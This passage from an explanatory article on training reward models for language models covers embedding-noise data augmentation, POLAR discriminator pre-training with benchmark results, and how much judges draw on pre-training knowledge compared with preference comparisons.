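2. The program adds a little random noise to the compressed version of each answer and restores it, which produces the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary answer.
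3. It pairs variants of preferred answers with variants of rejected ones, and the judge trains on these pairs along with the originals.

Starting from 1,000 human comparisons, this method produced better judges than having a language model write and label new answers, and it generated the data 18 times as fast. Tao and colleagues prove that the new pairs keep the original order if the noise is small and the network restores embeddings accurately. But because every new label is copied from an old one, the method teaches the judge only that similar answers deserve similar scores. It can't teach the judge anything about kinds of answers that the 1,000 comparisons didn't cover.

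*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which gives the judge its own pre-training stage. A program takes the opening of a text and picks two language models at random from a pool of 184 models and saved versions. The first model writes two continuations and the second writes one. The judge is given one of the first model's continuations as a reference and has to score the other one above the second model's. The program records which model wrote each continuation, so people don't have to label the examples.

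This stage used 3.6 trillion tokens, which narrows the gap with Microsoft AI's pre-training from a factor of over 1,000 to about 8. Even if every text was the maximum length allowed, the stage included more than 200 million labels, several times as many as Skywork-Reward-V2. But none of these labels is a judgment of which answer is better. The judge learns to detect differences between writers, then needs a smaller set of human rankings to learn which differences people care about. To score a policy's rollouts, it also needs a good reference answer to each prompt for comparison.

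Dou and colleagues separated the effects of the reference and the pre-training by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different 7-billion-parameter judges:

| Judge | Policy's average score on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human rankings, no reference answer | 59.7 |
| Fine-tuned on human rankings, with a reference answer | 60.8 |
| POLAR pre-training, then the same fine-tuning, with a reference answer | 63.2 |

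POLAR pre-training therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. Training the policy to copy the reference answers left its score at 56.4, so the judge contributed more than the content of those answers. The judge without POLAR pre-training predicted human preferences nearly as well, and the difference became clear only when the judges were used to train policies.

The judge also improved predictably with scale. In tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters, ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 8%. But Dou and colleagues expect the judge's training data to cost considerably more to prepare than ordinary pre-training data, because language models have to generate all of it, whereas most pre-training text already exists.

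### What a judge inherits

The main objection to all these ratios is that they leave out most of the data a judge was trained on. Microsoft AI's preference judge is fine-tuned from the same base model as its policy, so it was trained on the same 30 trillion tokens, plus 3.55 trillion in a later stage that emphasised science, mathematics and code. POLAR's judges also started from an existing language model. Since such a judge has already learned grammar, chemistry and Python, it needs comparisons only to learn how to turn that knowledge into a verdict, and the shortage is of examples of judging rather than of general knowledge.

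The judges that work well after training on small datasets support this view. Liu, Yan and colleagues trained only the rubric writer, on 3,000 examples, and had an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model apply its rubrics. This combination averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for a 70-billion-parameter scalar judge. Fine-tuning the Qwen3 model on the other 3,000 examples raised the average only to 87.0%. The probe that scored rubric criteria needed labels on only 500 responses. In both cases, however, a much stronger model supplied the training data, so some of the skill came from that model.

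Jian and colleagues found that knowledge alone doesn't make a model a good judge. Without special training, GPT-4o scored 79.0% on the original RewardBench and Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%. Training Qwen3-8B as a scalar judge on ordinary comparisons raised its score to 86.3%. An older 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge reached 92.5%. Jian and colleagues attribute this higher score to its larger training set, and conclude that scalar judges need a lot of training data.

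But on RM-Bench, the scalar judge scored slightly below the untrained Qwen3-8B's 71.0%, while Jian and colleagues' generative judge did much better than either. Writing out its reasoning may let the generative judge use more of what the base model has already learned, whereas a scalar judge has to learn a new way of producing a number. The number of comparisons a judge needs therefore depends partly on how well its design uses that earlier learning.

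Knowledge from pre-training helps a judge least when the judge has to follow a particular group's preferences. A model pre-trained on enough medical text can recognise a dangerous dose without training on any comparisons. But to predict whether a particular group of patients would prefer a short answer or a thorough one, it needs examples of their choices, and 15 million votes from StackExchange are a poor substitute for those.
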